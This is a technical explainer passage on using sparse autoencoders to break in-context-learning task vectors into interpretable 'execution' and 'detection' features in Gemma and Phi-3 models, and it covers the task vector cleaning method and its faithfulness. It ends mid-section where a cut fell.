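# Sparse autoencoder features for detecting and executing in-context tasks

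## What is a task vector, and what does a sparse autoencoder do?

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given the text "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" will usually continue with "slow", without an instruction to produce antonyms. The completed pairs are called *demonstrations*, and the final input is the *query*. A *few-shot* prompt has several demonstrations before the query, while a *zero-shot* prompt has only the query. If the prompt is just "fast →", the model can't determine whether the arrow introduces an antonym, a translation or a comparative.

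In 2023 two research groups found that a model's internal record of the task can largely be copied out as a single list of numbers, called a *task vector*. Inserting the antonym vector while the model processes "fast →" tends to make it produce "slow", even though the prompt contains no demonstration. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) argue that a task vector is a sum of parts that a person can read, rather than one indivisible direction. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In their account, the entries that matter for tasks fall into two families: execution features, which are active just before an answer, and detection features, which are active on the token that completes a demonstration.

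Kharlapenko (2024) published the first results, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, on the AI Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, on 12 August 2024. Kharlapenko and colleagues released the full paper as a preprint in April 2025 and published it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

### The prompt and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The antonym prompts open with a short instruction, "Follow the pattern:", and then give one pair per line. Kharlapenko and colleagues sort the tokens of such a prompt by the part they play:

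- **Prompt:** the tokens of the opening instruction.
- **Input:** the last token before an arrow, such as "hot".
- **Arrow:** the "→" itself.
- **Output:** the last token before a line break, such as "cold".
- **Newline:** the line break.

Leftovers, for instance the first pieces of a word that takes up several tokens, go into a group named "extra".

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

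$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its attention head number $j$. Attention heads move information from one position to another. Anything that the stream at the last arrow holds about "hot" and "cold" therefore got there through attention. After the final layer the model turns the stream at the last position into probabilities for the next token. Since the last token of the prompt is an arrow, the stream at that arrow is a natural place to look for the task.

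### How to make a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, guessed that a model's early layers compress the demonstrations into one vector and its later layers apply that vector to the query. To test this, they had to separate the two stages. For antonyms, the procedure amounts to giving the model some demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "tall →", and copying the residual stream at the final arrow after a chosen layer. They use a dummy query because a vector copied from the real one might simply contain the answer. They then run the model on the real query alone, "fast →", and at the same layer overwrite the arrow's residual stream with the copy.

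Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, inserting the task vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same models without the vector reached only 10–20%. In another test, Hendel and colleagues showed a model demonstrations of verbs being changed to the past tense, but inserted the vector for the gerund (the "-ing" form). The model gave the gerund 95% of the time. With two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the output matched the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases.

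Todd and colleagues used an average of the stream instead of a copy. They took the average at the last token of many antonym prompts, after a given layer, and added it to the stream of a zero-shot prompt. At layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find the attention heads that carry information about the task, they ran the model on prompts with shuffled outputs, so that the pairs no longer showed any rule, and replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's mean output on proper prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer is the head's *indirect effect*. They summed the mean outputs of the ten heads with the largest indirect effects and called the result a *function vector*.

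Hendel and colleagues take the whole state at one position in one prompt and overwrite another state with it, whereas Todd and colleagues average over many prompts, keep only the output of a small set of attention heads, and add the result to the existing state. The choice of heads makes a large difference. On six tasks in GPT-J, counting only queries the model could answer with ten demonstrations, zero-shot accuracy was 5.5% with no intervention, 9.5% with the plain average of the stream, and 57.5% with the function vector. These figures are for insertion at layer 9. The layer matters too, since the plain average did better on antonyms at layer 12. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tries another way to pick the heads for function vectors, based on how far they deviate from a mean-field prediction.

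The recipe of Kharlapenko and colleagues is the plain average, with the difference that it uses the arrows of the demonstrations as well as the last one. If $A$ is the set of all arrow tokens in a batch of few-shot prompts for task $t$, the task vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_t = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} h_\ell(i)$$

and to use it one adds $v_t$ to the stream at the arrow of a zero-shot prompt. Judging by the GPT-J figures this is the cruder of the available constructions. It does suit a sparse autoencoder better than a sum of head outputs would, because it is an average of the very kind of vector on which the autoencoder trains.

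*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a model has formed a task vector when inserting the vector brings performance above that of the zero-shot prompt and close to that of the few-shot prompt. The middle layers do best by this standard. Hendel and colleagues found that performance peaked at a similar intermediate depth in all their models, and Kharlapenko and colleagues settled on layer 12 of their 18-layer model.

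None of this shows what is inside the vector. Hendel and colleagues tried to interpret it by finding the vocabulary words it most resembles. For French-to-English translation, the top ten included "English" and "equivalent", but also "Mason", "gram" and "Santi". The list hints at the task but does little to break the vector into its components. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (June 2025) still described how task vectors emerge and encode a task as poorly understood.

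### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single coordinate of a residual vector tends to respond to many unrelated things, so reading the coordinates one by one does not help to interpret the vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a proposed explanation called *superposition*. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need to represent many more concepts than that. It can still fit them in by letting their directions overlap somewhat, if only a few concepts are present at any one time. Undoing this means looking for a large set of directions such that each observed vector is a sum of only a few of them.

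An SAE learns such a set from examples. It has an *encoder*, which decides how strongly each dictionary entry is present in an input vector $x$, and a *decoder*, which rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold $\theta$ and sets it to zero otherwise. Each entry of the dictionary is a *feature*, with an *activation* $f_i$ that measures how strongly it is present and a *direction* $d_i$, the matching column of $W_{dec}$. The reconstruction is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant: $b_{dec} + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$. Nearly all the activations are zero.

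As a toy example with made-up numbers, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, where $d_3$ stands for "an antonym comes next". The encoder measures how far the input points along each direction, the biases are zero, and every threshold is 1.8. For the input $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, which is twice $d_3$, the encoder computes 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Only 2.0 exceeds the threshold, so the activations are $(0, 0, 2.0)$. The decoder then returns $2.0 \times d_3 = (1.2, 1.6)$, which reconstructs the input exactly from one feature.

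Without the thresholds, all three features would be active and the decoder would return $(2.4, 3.2)$, twice the right length. Lowering all the biases by 1.6 would turn off the two unwanted features, but it would also reduce the wanted one from 2.0 to 0.4. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced thresholded SAEs to avoid this trade-off between false positives and underestimated strengths.

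Training adjusts the weights to lower

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a *sparsity penalty*, where $S$ grows with the number or size of the active features and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the input in the toy case moves to $(1.3, 1.5)$, the third feature's activation becomes 1.98, the reconstruction is about $(1.19, 1.58)$, and the squared error is about 0.02. If $S$ counts active features, activating a second one lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ therefore leads to fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

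The most common penalty is the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), which is easier to train with than a count but pulls every activation towards zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the simplest example, in which a single feature whose correct value is 1 settles at one half when $\lambda = 1$. Their *gated* SAE detects which features are present in one step and estimates their strengths in another, and the penalty applies only to the first step. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained gated SAEs and then converted them to the threshold form, so the two formulas above also describe their SAEs.

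Training an SAE does not show what its features mean. The two usual ways to find out, according to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), are to collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and to intervene on the model along the feature's direction. Cunningham and colleagues did both for a feature that was active on apostrophes. When they removed it, the prediction that worsened most was the "s" that follows in words like "let's". Not every feature is this easy to interpret. They also had a language model write a description of each feature and scored how well the description predicted the feature's activations. The first five features of one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In this literature, "feature" means an entry that the SAE learned, whether or not a person can make sense of it, so interpretability has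 to be checked for each feature.

Passing the antonym vector through the encoder to identify its parts works badly, partly because the SAE was not trained on averages over many positions.

### Steering, ablation and loss

*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, $h \to h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector can be a whole task vector or the direction of a single feature. Steering tests whether adding the vector is enough to cause a behaviour.

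*Ablation*, the opposite intervention, removes a feature's contribution $f_i d_i$ from the stream to test whether the model was relying on it. Kharlapenko and colleagues set the activation to zero. Some other work sets it to its average value, but zero is a more natural baseline for features that are absent from most inputs.

They mostly measure the effect of either with the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer, so lower is better. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Loss picks up small changes that accuracy misses, but a large relative improvement does not always mean that the model now answers correctly. If steering raises the probability of "slow" from 0.001 to 0.05, the loss falls by more than half, from 6.9 to 3.0, but the model will still nearly always give a different answer.

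### The model and the tasks

Most of the experiments use Gemma 1 2B, the smaller of two open models that the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024) described in *Gemma*. It has 18 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and about 2.5 billion parameters, including the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors. Google intended it to run on CPUs and on devices, so it was small even when it came out. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer, each on about 150 million tokens of web text. The feature numbers in one layer go above 31,000, so the dictionary there has at least fifteen directions for each dimension of the residual stream.

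They tested 23 tasks. Twenty come from the collection of Todd and colleagues, and they added the three list tasks themselves.

| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (8) | country to capital; location to country, continent, language or religion; person to profession or language; football player to position | France → Paris |
| Grammatical or lexical (6) | antonyms; singular to plural; plural to singular; present tense to simple past, past perfect or gerund | hot → cold |
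| Translation (6) | English to French, Spanish or Italian, and each of these to English | bonjour → hello |
| List position (3) | first, second or last element of a list of four | a, b, c, d → a |

These tasks are all short mappings from one item to another, and most of them appear many times in the web text used to train the model. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that this setting covers only a subset of in-context learning as people use it. A prompt whose examples teach a rule absent from the model's training data might work quite differently, since the model would have no existing direction for that rule, like the one for antonyms, that the examples could activate.

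## How is a task vector broken down into a few features?

The simplest way to look for the parts of a task vector is to pass it through the SAE's encoder, like any other residual vector, and see which features are active. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried this on Gemma 1 2B at layer 12. They got more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The decoder's reconstruction from those features also lowered the loss noticeably less than the original vector did.

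*Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* describes an earlier, less successful attempt on Phi-3 Mini, an open Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The encoder returned about 100 active features for a task vector. Some of the antonym features made sense. One was active in the phrase "federal government and individual states", and another in a line of code that defines "likes" and then "hates". But most of the task-related features were hard to pick out among *dense* features, which are active on a large share of all tokens, and features that respond to any repeated pattern. Steering with the rebuilt vector was much less effective for antonyms and did almost nothing for English-to-Spanish translation.

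An SAE learns from the residual streams of single tokens, whereas a task vector is an average over every arrow in a batch of prompts. A hypothetical feature with an activation of 5 on one arrow in ten and zero on the rest contributes only 0.5 to the average, so if its threshold is 1.8, the encoder returns zero for it. Because the directions in the dictionary overlap, many small contributions like this can also add up along the direction of an unrelated feature and push it over its threshold. Averaging preserves at full strength whatever all the arrows have in common, which includes the task but also the list format, the fact that the token is an arrow, and anything else present on nearly every token. This would explain why dense features were so prominent.

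One could encode each arrow separately and average the activations afterwards, so that every input to the SAE is an ordinary residual vector rather than an average. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried averaging before and after encoding as starting points for the method they eventually adopted, and the two performed about equally well. So the averaging may not be the whole problem, though the later optimisation could have hidden a difference.

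### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

Task vectors are a kind of *steering vector*. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, looked for general reasons why SAEs handle these vectors badly. Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B each of 290 multiple-choice questions twice, once followed by the corrigible answer and once by the other answer. They subtracted the second residual stream from the first at the answer token in layer 14, then averaged these differences to get the steering vector. They decomposed it with a 16,384-feature SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs.

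A vector made in this way is much shorter than an ordinary residual vector. The encoder computes $W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$ before it applies the thresholds, so if $x$ is short, the constant $b_{enc}$ determines most of the result. To show this, Mayne and colleagues encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features at all, and compared the five most active features for each vector:

| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
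|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | outside the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | outside the top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Features 4888 and 15603 were the top two for the corrigibility steering vector and for the steering vectors of six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. The corrigibility column therefore mostly reflects constants of the SAE rather than corrigibility.

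Scaling the vector to a normal length does not help, because the vector lacks a default component that ordinary residual vectors share whatever the text is about, and scaling does not restore it. This component is strongly negative along feature 4888, and the encoder has a bias of 86.20 for that feature to cancel it, so the sum is normally near zero. Subtracting one residual vector from another removes the default component, but the encoder still adds the bias.

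Subtraction also creates negative weights. A feature that is more active with the non-corrigible answer should have a negative weight in the corrigibility vector, but an SAE can only return zero or a positive number. Of the features that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the non-corrigible ones. For each of the seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues looked at the 100 features with the largest differences and found that 44 to 58 of those differences were negative.

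An SAE can miss a feature that has a negative weight in a steering vector and report a misleading one instead. Feature 14004 was strongly active on non-corrigible prompts, so its true weight in the steering vector is negative, but the SAE gave it zero. The SAE reported feature 3517 as active, which hardly ever responds to either kind of prompt but points in nearly the opposite direction to 14004 (a cosine similarity of −0.82). Moving away from 14004 therefore has much the same effect on the encoder as moving towards 3517.

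Less of this applies to task vectors, because a task vector is a plain average of residual vectors with nothing subtracted. It keeps the default component, so there's no reason to expect the encoder's bias to outweigh it. And if every residual vector is a sum of features with positive weights, their average is too. The clutter in a task vector seems to consist largely of dense features that really are present on the arrow tokens instead.

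Negative weights could still matter when the task vector is used on a zero-shot prompt. The arrow in that prompt already has its own residual stream, and getting the model to do the task might involve suppressing something in it, such as a tendency to repeat the input word. There is some evidence that suppression matters in steering generally. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda broke down a vector that steers an older model, GPT-2 XL, towards talk of weddings. The vector is the residual stream for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus the one for "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Including the top three or five features of the subtracted sentence drastically improved their sparse version of the vector, though they were not sure why.

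A later paper, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), changes the SAE instead of the input. It trains the SAE on steering vectors, which removes the mismatch between training data and input. It also leaves out the decoder's constant, so each rebuilt vector is only a weighted sum of dictionary directions. The weights still can't be negative, and someone has to interpret the new dictionary's entries from scratch.

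### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

If only the encoder fails on unusual inputs, one can keep the decoder's dictionary and choose the entries by some other procedure. Lewis Smith, in the same Google DeepMind update, calls this *inference-time optimisation*. He uses an existing algorithm called gradient pursuit, which builds up the list of features greedily. Let $v$ be the vector to decompose, $z_i$ the weight on feature $i$, and $S$ the set of features chosen so far. At the start all the weights are zero and $S$ is empty. One round goes as follows:

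1. Compute what the current weights fail to explain, $r = v - \sum_i z_i d_i$.
2. Add to $S$ the feature whose direction has the largest inner product with $r$.
3. For each feature in $S$, compute the inner product $g_i = d_i \cdot r$. These numbers give the direction in which to change the weights.
4. Compute $c = \sum_{i \in S} g_i d_i$ and the step size $\eta = (c \cdot r)/(c \cdot c)$, which reduces the squared error as much as a move in that direction can.
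5. Replace each $z_i$ in $S$ by $z_i + \eta g_i$, or by zero if that is negative.

The procedure stops after a fixed number of rounds, which caps the number of features.

The toy dictionary from the previous section shows how this works, with $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. For the vector $(1.3, 1.5)$, the three inner products are 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98, so the algorithm picks $d_3$ and gives it a weight of 1.98. That leaves $(0.112, -0.084)$ unexplained. In the next round, $d_1$ has the largest inner product with this remainder, 0.112, which becomes its weight. This reduces the squared error from about 0.020 to 0.007. The algorithm doesn't use an encoder, so the vector doesn't need to resemble the SAE's training data.

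Smith found that gradient pursuit's reconstructions of ordinary activations preserved more of the model's performance than the encoder's did with the same number of active features. But it worked badly on task vectors. On Phi-3, the first 30 or so features it chose were dense in some cases. On Gemma 1 2B, Kharlapenko and colleagues used it to choose 5 or 20 features, and these did not preserve most of the vector's effect on the loss.

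Gradient pursuit chooses features to minimise squared reconstruction error, so it can favour features that contribute little to the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task vector is the sum of a dense direction with weight 10 and an antonym direction with weight 2, at right angles to each other. If only one feature is allowed, gradient pursuit chooses the dense direction, because that leaves a squared error of 4, while the antonym direction would leave 100. But the antonym direction is the part that produces "slow" after "fast →", and the activation at the arrow in a zero-shot prompt probably already contains plenty of the dense direction. If 30 dense directions have larger weights than the antonym direction, gradient pursuit will choose the antonym direction thirty-first.

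### Task vector cleaning

Most residual vectors come with no better target than accurate reconstruction. A task vector does have one, because its purpose is to make the model give the right answers, and one can measure how well it does so and differentiate the result. *Task vector cleaning*, the method of Kharlapenko and colleagues, uses this directly:

1. Run the model on 16 prompts with 16 demonstrations each, average the residual stream over the arrows, and encode the average. The activations become the starting weights $w$.
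2. Decode the weights into a vector $v_w$.
3. Add $v_w$ to the residual stream at the arrow of 24 zero-shot prompts, and compute the loss on the correct answers.
4. Add a penalty for large weights, and compute how the total changes with each weight.
5. Adjust the weights a little to lower the total, and go back to step 2.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{NLL}(w) + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

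where $\mathcal{L}_{NLL}$ is the loss on the answers and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The model and the SAE's dictionary stay fixed throughout, and only the weights change. The optimiser is Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.15. Adam rescales the gradients, so each weight moves by very roughly 0.15 per step at first, whether its gradient is large or small. The process ends when the number of non-zero weights has stayed the same for 50 steps, or after 1,000 steps at most. On Gemma 1 2B it usually takes 100 to 200 steps, which is less than a minute of computing. A further 24 word pairs serve as the test set. Larger training batches made the process much slower and did not noticeably improve the features.

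The method did not work when Kharlapenko's group started from random weights instead of the encoder's output. So the encoder's output, though cluttered, is still useful as a rough list of candidate features.

Because the penalty rises at the same rate $\lambda$ however small a weight gets, it keeps pushing a useless weight all the way down to zero. (A penalty on squared weights would weaken as the weight shrank and would leave a small remainder.) In practice, though, Adam moves in steps, and a weight of 0.05 that drops by 0.15 lands at −0.10 and then bounces back. This would give weights that hover around zero without settling there. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't spell out how exact zeros arise, but the formula for their decoder suggests an answer, because it contains the thresholds:

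$$v_w = b_{dec} + \sum_i w_i\, H(w_i - \theta_i)\, d_i$$

Here $H$ is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. When a weight falls below its threshold $\theta_i$, its feature contributes nothing to the vector. A small change in that weight then doesn't affect the model's answers, so the loss provides no gradient to raise it, and the penalty shrinks it to zero.

The same reasoning applies to features that the encoder initially set to zero. If the code decodes this way, cleaning can remove features from the initial list and reweight the rest, but it cannot add new ones. That would fit the 2024 post, which describes the search as confined to a space of 10 to 100 dimensions defined by the SAE features.

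This invented example has two features, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and both thresholds set to 1.8. Feature A starts with a weight of 4 and lowers the loss by 0.002 per unit of weight. Feature B starts with a weight of 3 and lowers the loss by 0.05 per unit at first, but this reduction shrinks by 0.01 with each unit added.

Each unit of A's weight adds 0.01 to the penalty but lowers the loss by only 0.002, so the optimiser reduces the weight. After about 15 steps it reaches 1.8 and the decoder drops the feature. Losing A raises the loss by 0.008. Each unit added to B's weight also adds 0.01 to the penalty but initially lowers the loss by 0.05, so B's weight grows until an extra unit would lower the loss by only 0.01, which happens at a weight of 7. This growth lowers the loss by 0.12. The weights add up to 7 before and after, so the penalty is unchanged, but the vector now has one feature instead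 of two and the loss is 0.112 lower. Cleaning can therefore make a vector both sparser and more effective.

As the example shows, $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of weight. A feature is removed if it reduces the loss by less than $\lambda$ per unit of weight, so features removed at a high $\lambda$ may still be relevant.

### How well cleaning works

On Phi-3, cleaning cut the number of active features from around 100 to between 8 and 15. On Gemma 1 2B, it left 5 to 15 features at layer 12 for most tasks. Kharlapenko's group judged a large portion of the remaining Phi-3 features to be related to the task. Some dense features also remained, and removing them significantly hurt performance, so part of what makes the cleaned vector effective is still hard to interpret.

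Kharlapenko and colleagues compared cleaning with the alternatives by steering Gemma 1 2B at every layer with five kinds of vector: the original task vector, the plain SAE reconstruction, gradient pursuit with 5 features, gradient pursuit with 20, and the cleaned vector. Averaged over all tasks, the cleaned vector performed about as well as the original until layer 14. That range includes layer 12, the source of the task vector they study.

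They also varied $\lambda$ on four models: Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. Their score for a method is

$$\frac{L_{TV} - L_{method}}{L_{zero}}$$

where the three losses are those with the original task vector, with the cleaned or rebuilt vector, and with no steering. A score of zero means the method did as well as the original vector, and a positive score means it did better. Cleaning often scored above zero, while gradient pursuit rarely did and almost always came out below cleaning. With $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.025, performance stayed roughly intact and the number of active features fell a good deal. Across the models the reduction was consistently 50–80%. (Some settings, such as the learning rate, had to change from model to model.)

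A 50–80% cut is smaller than the drop from 100 features to about ten in the first Phi-3 experiments, partly because some encodings started with fewer features. For a vector with a dozen features, a 70% cut leaves about four, few enough to check by hand.

Cleaning worked better with SAEs that have more features active at once. Smith had noticed something similar with gradient pursuit in a small model, where the dictionary from an SAE with about 99 active features per input gave the best results even when he allowed only a few features in the reconstruction. So a dictionary that seems too dense for reading single activations may be better for cleaning task vectors.

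Kharlapenko's group ran one test of whether a cleaned vector transfers to harder material. They made an English-to-Spanish vector from single words and used it on whole sentences from a public collection of translations. The loss was 18.125 with the original vector and 14.68 with the cleaned one. If the loss is the total for a sentence, cleaning the vector made the reference translation about 30 times more probable, but its probability was still below one in a million. A probability that low isn't surprising, because a sentence can have many good translations. This is a single comparison on a single task, and without the unsteered model's loss it's hard to say how much either vector helped.

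### Are these features that the model uses?

Cleaning selects features for their effect on the loss, so the optimiser may lower the loss through a mechanism the model doesn't use when it learns a task from demonstrations. The 2024 post acknowledges this problem. It rates the method's faithfulness to the original task vector as low and compares cleaning to *distributed alignment search* (DAS). DAS trains a direction in a model's internal state so that copying the state's component along that direction from one prompt into another changes the output as intended.

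Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a search like this can mislead. In a simple example, the model's state has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second is zero on both prompts, but would change the output if it were non-zero. Prompt A has the state $(1, 0)$ and prompt B has $(-1, 0)$. DAS may settle on the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, because replacing B's component along the diagonal with A's adds $(1, 1)$ to B's state and gives $(0, 1)$. The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, so the output changes. The intervention has switched on a *dormant pathway*, but the result makes it look as though the diagonal carries the difference between the prompts.

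Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in a task where a GPT-style model has to work out which of two people's names should end a sentence. A trained direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and this one passed further checks. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion.

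Cleaning operates on the residual stream, so that argument gives it some support. It also has much less freedom than DAS, which can learn any direction, because it only sets the weights of features that the SAE learned from ordinary text and that the encoder picked out of a real task vector. But steering is more vulnerable than DAS in one respect, because it adds a vector and can therefore work with any direction that promotes the right answers, even a dormant one. DAS needs a direction whose value differs between the prompts, since otherwise there is nothing to copy. The encoder's list of candidates is also unreliable, for the reasons given above.

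The lower loss of the cleaned vectors also doesn't show that they capture the task more purely. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied a similar problem with DAS, where copying one learned direction of a state often changes the output more than copying the whole state. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole shifts the output by 1 and one part shifts it by 3, the rest must shift it by −2. When they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared.

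The DAS result doesn't transfer exactly to cleaning, because DAS learns directions and cleaning only learns weights. But cleaning has the same kind of objective, in which a lower loss is always better. Some of the gain over the original vector may come from deleting interfering features, which would be harmless, but some may come from pushing useful features to strengths they never reach in a real few-shot prompt. We can't distinguish these from the loss alone. Following Tanyel and Ayvaz, one could clean a vector to match the original's effect and see whether the same features survive.

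The 24 test pairs don't settle the matter either. They show that the vector has not just memorised the training answers, but a dormant pathway that promotes antonyms would promote them for new words too. In fact one can choose a few effective features without decomposing any vector at all. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts from a set of texts that the model's output should come to resemble. It approximates the objective as a quadratic function of the feature weights $z$,

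$$\tilde{J}(z) = t^\top z + \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top Q z$$

where $t$ holds the first-order effect of each feature and $Q$ the second-order effects, including those between pairs of features. For a chosen set $S$ of features the best weights are then $-Q_{SS}^{-1} t_S$. Nothing in this calculation refers to a state that the model formed by itself. A small set of features that steers well is therefore no proof that the model had combined them in that way.

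The main counterevidence comes from an experiment on Phi-3. Cleaned vectors there had an effect at much earlier layers than the original task vectors did, as one would expect if the optimiser had found a trick. The features at these layers were also harder to interpret. So the researchers cleaned a task vector at layer 4, inserted it there, and collected the residual stream at layer 18. If the layer-4 vector acted through an unrelated route, the result at layer 18 might look nothing like the task vector that normally forms there.

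The ordinary layer-18 vector and the one produced from layer 4 looked fairly similar. The 2024 post lists the top 25 SAE features of each, and 15 features are on both lists. Two random lists would hardly ever share even one, since the dictionary has tens of thousands of features. The group also found that task-related features had gained relative weight, and concluded that the method may be using the model's own way of forming task vectors.

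I would expect a good part of that overlap regardless of the task, however.

Dense features are active on most tokens, so they would appear on the lists for almost any two vectors. The useful comparison would be with the layer-18 vector of a different task or with an unsteered prompt, but the post gives neither. The lists appear to be for antonyms, since they contain two of the four antonym-related features that the post describes. The ordinary vector's list includes both feature 21885 and the "likes" and "hates" feature. Only feature 21885 is also on the other list, where it moves up from 24th place to 14th.

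Another problem with the design is that features for "an antonym comes next" could be active at layer 18 even if the layer-4 vector got the model to produce antonyms by an unusual route, because the model would still have to prepare an antonym as its next word by then. The experiment therefore makes it less likely that cleaning finds arbitrary directions with no connection to the model's normal processing of the task, but it provides little evidence about whether the model uses those particular features and weights at layer 4.

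The post proposes a more direct check: pick features by hand for their meaning, tune only their weights, and see how low the loss gets. If these readable features alone did as well as the cleaned vector, it would be less likely that the cleaned vector relies on a hidden trick. The wedding experiment on GPT-2 XL gives some reason for caution, because a vector made only of hand-picked, interpretable features steered much worse than the original. Kharlapenko and colleagues then ran a stricter test, steering with one feature at a time at a common strength to remove the effect of the optimiser's weights.

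## Can a single execution feature make a model perform a task?

Cleaning leaves a handful of features in each task vector, and some of them have no obvious connection to the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call a feature an *execution feature* if it is active in ordinary text where the task happens to come up and its activation peaks on the token just before the task is complete.

The antonym feature in layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, number 11618, has both marks. In a phrase like "hot and cold" it is active on "and". The model has not reached "cold" at that point, so the feature can't be a reaction to a finished pair of opposites. It seems to reflect an expectation that an opposite is about to come. Layer 12 has similar features for other tasks:

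| Feature | Task | Text in which it is active |
|---|---|---|
| 11618 | antonyms | "northern and southern", "light and darkness", "import and domestic" |
| 15554 | present tense to gerund | "traveling and visiting", "participating in or observing" |
| 5579 | translation to English | "joie de vivre (joy of life)", "jihad, or struggle" |
| 850 | location to country | "Oslo Norway", "northwest Spain" |
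| 13458 | person to profession | "Philip Clarke, research fellow" |

The passages come from FineWeb, the web text dataset on which the group also trained its SAEs. The researchers sampled from successive 0.5-wide bands of activation strength, so the samples include weak activations as well as the strongest ones. Some features were much easier to interpret than others. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary and how often the web text contains anything like the task.

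### Where the features are active in a few-shot prompt

In a few-shot prompt, the token before an answer is the arrow, so execution features should be active mostly on arrows. To check this, Kharlapenko and colleagues computed each feature's *activation mass* on each type of token, which is the sum of its activations on all tokens of that type in a batch of prompts. If $T_k$ is the set of tokens of type $k$ and $f(i)$ is the feature's activation on token $i$, the share of the mass on that type is

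$$\frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} f(i)}{\sum_{i} f(i)}$$

Averaged over all tasks, arrows had 89.8% of the mass, output tokens 6.5%, input tokens 3.2% and newlines 0.5%. The opening instruction's tokens had none. Each demonstration has one arrow, one input token, one output token and one newline, so the arrows' large share isn't because there are more of them.

This result follows partly from how the group selected the features. They came from a vector that averages the residual stream over arrows, and cleaning kept them because they helped when added at an arrow, so a feature that was never active on arrows had little chance of being selected. The selection does not explain why the features activate so little on other tokens, though. A dense feature would also have appeared in the arrow average, but its activation mass would have been spread over every type of token.

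### Steering with one feature

To test single features, Kharlapenko and colleagues took one feature $f$ at a time and added its direction $d_f$ to the residual stream at the arrow of zero-shot prompts, in layer 12:

$$h \to h + 15\, d_f$$

They then measured the loss on the correct answer over 32 random pairs from a task $t$, and divided it by the loss without steering:

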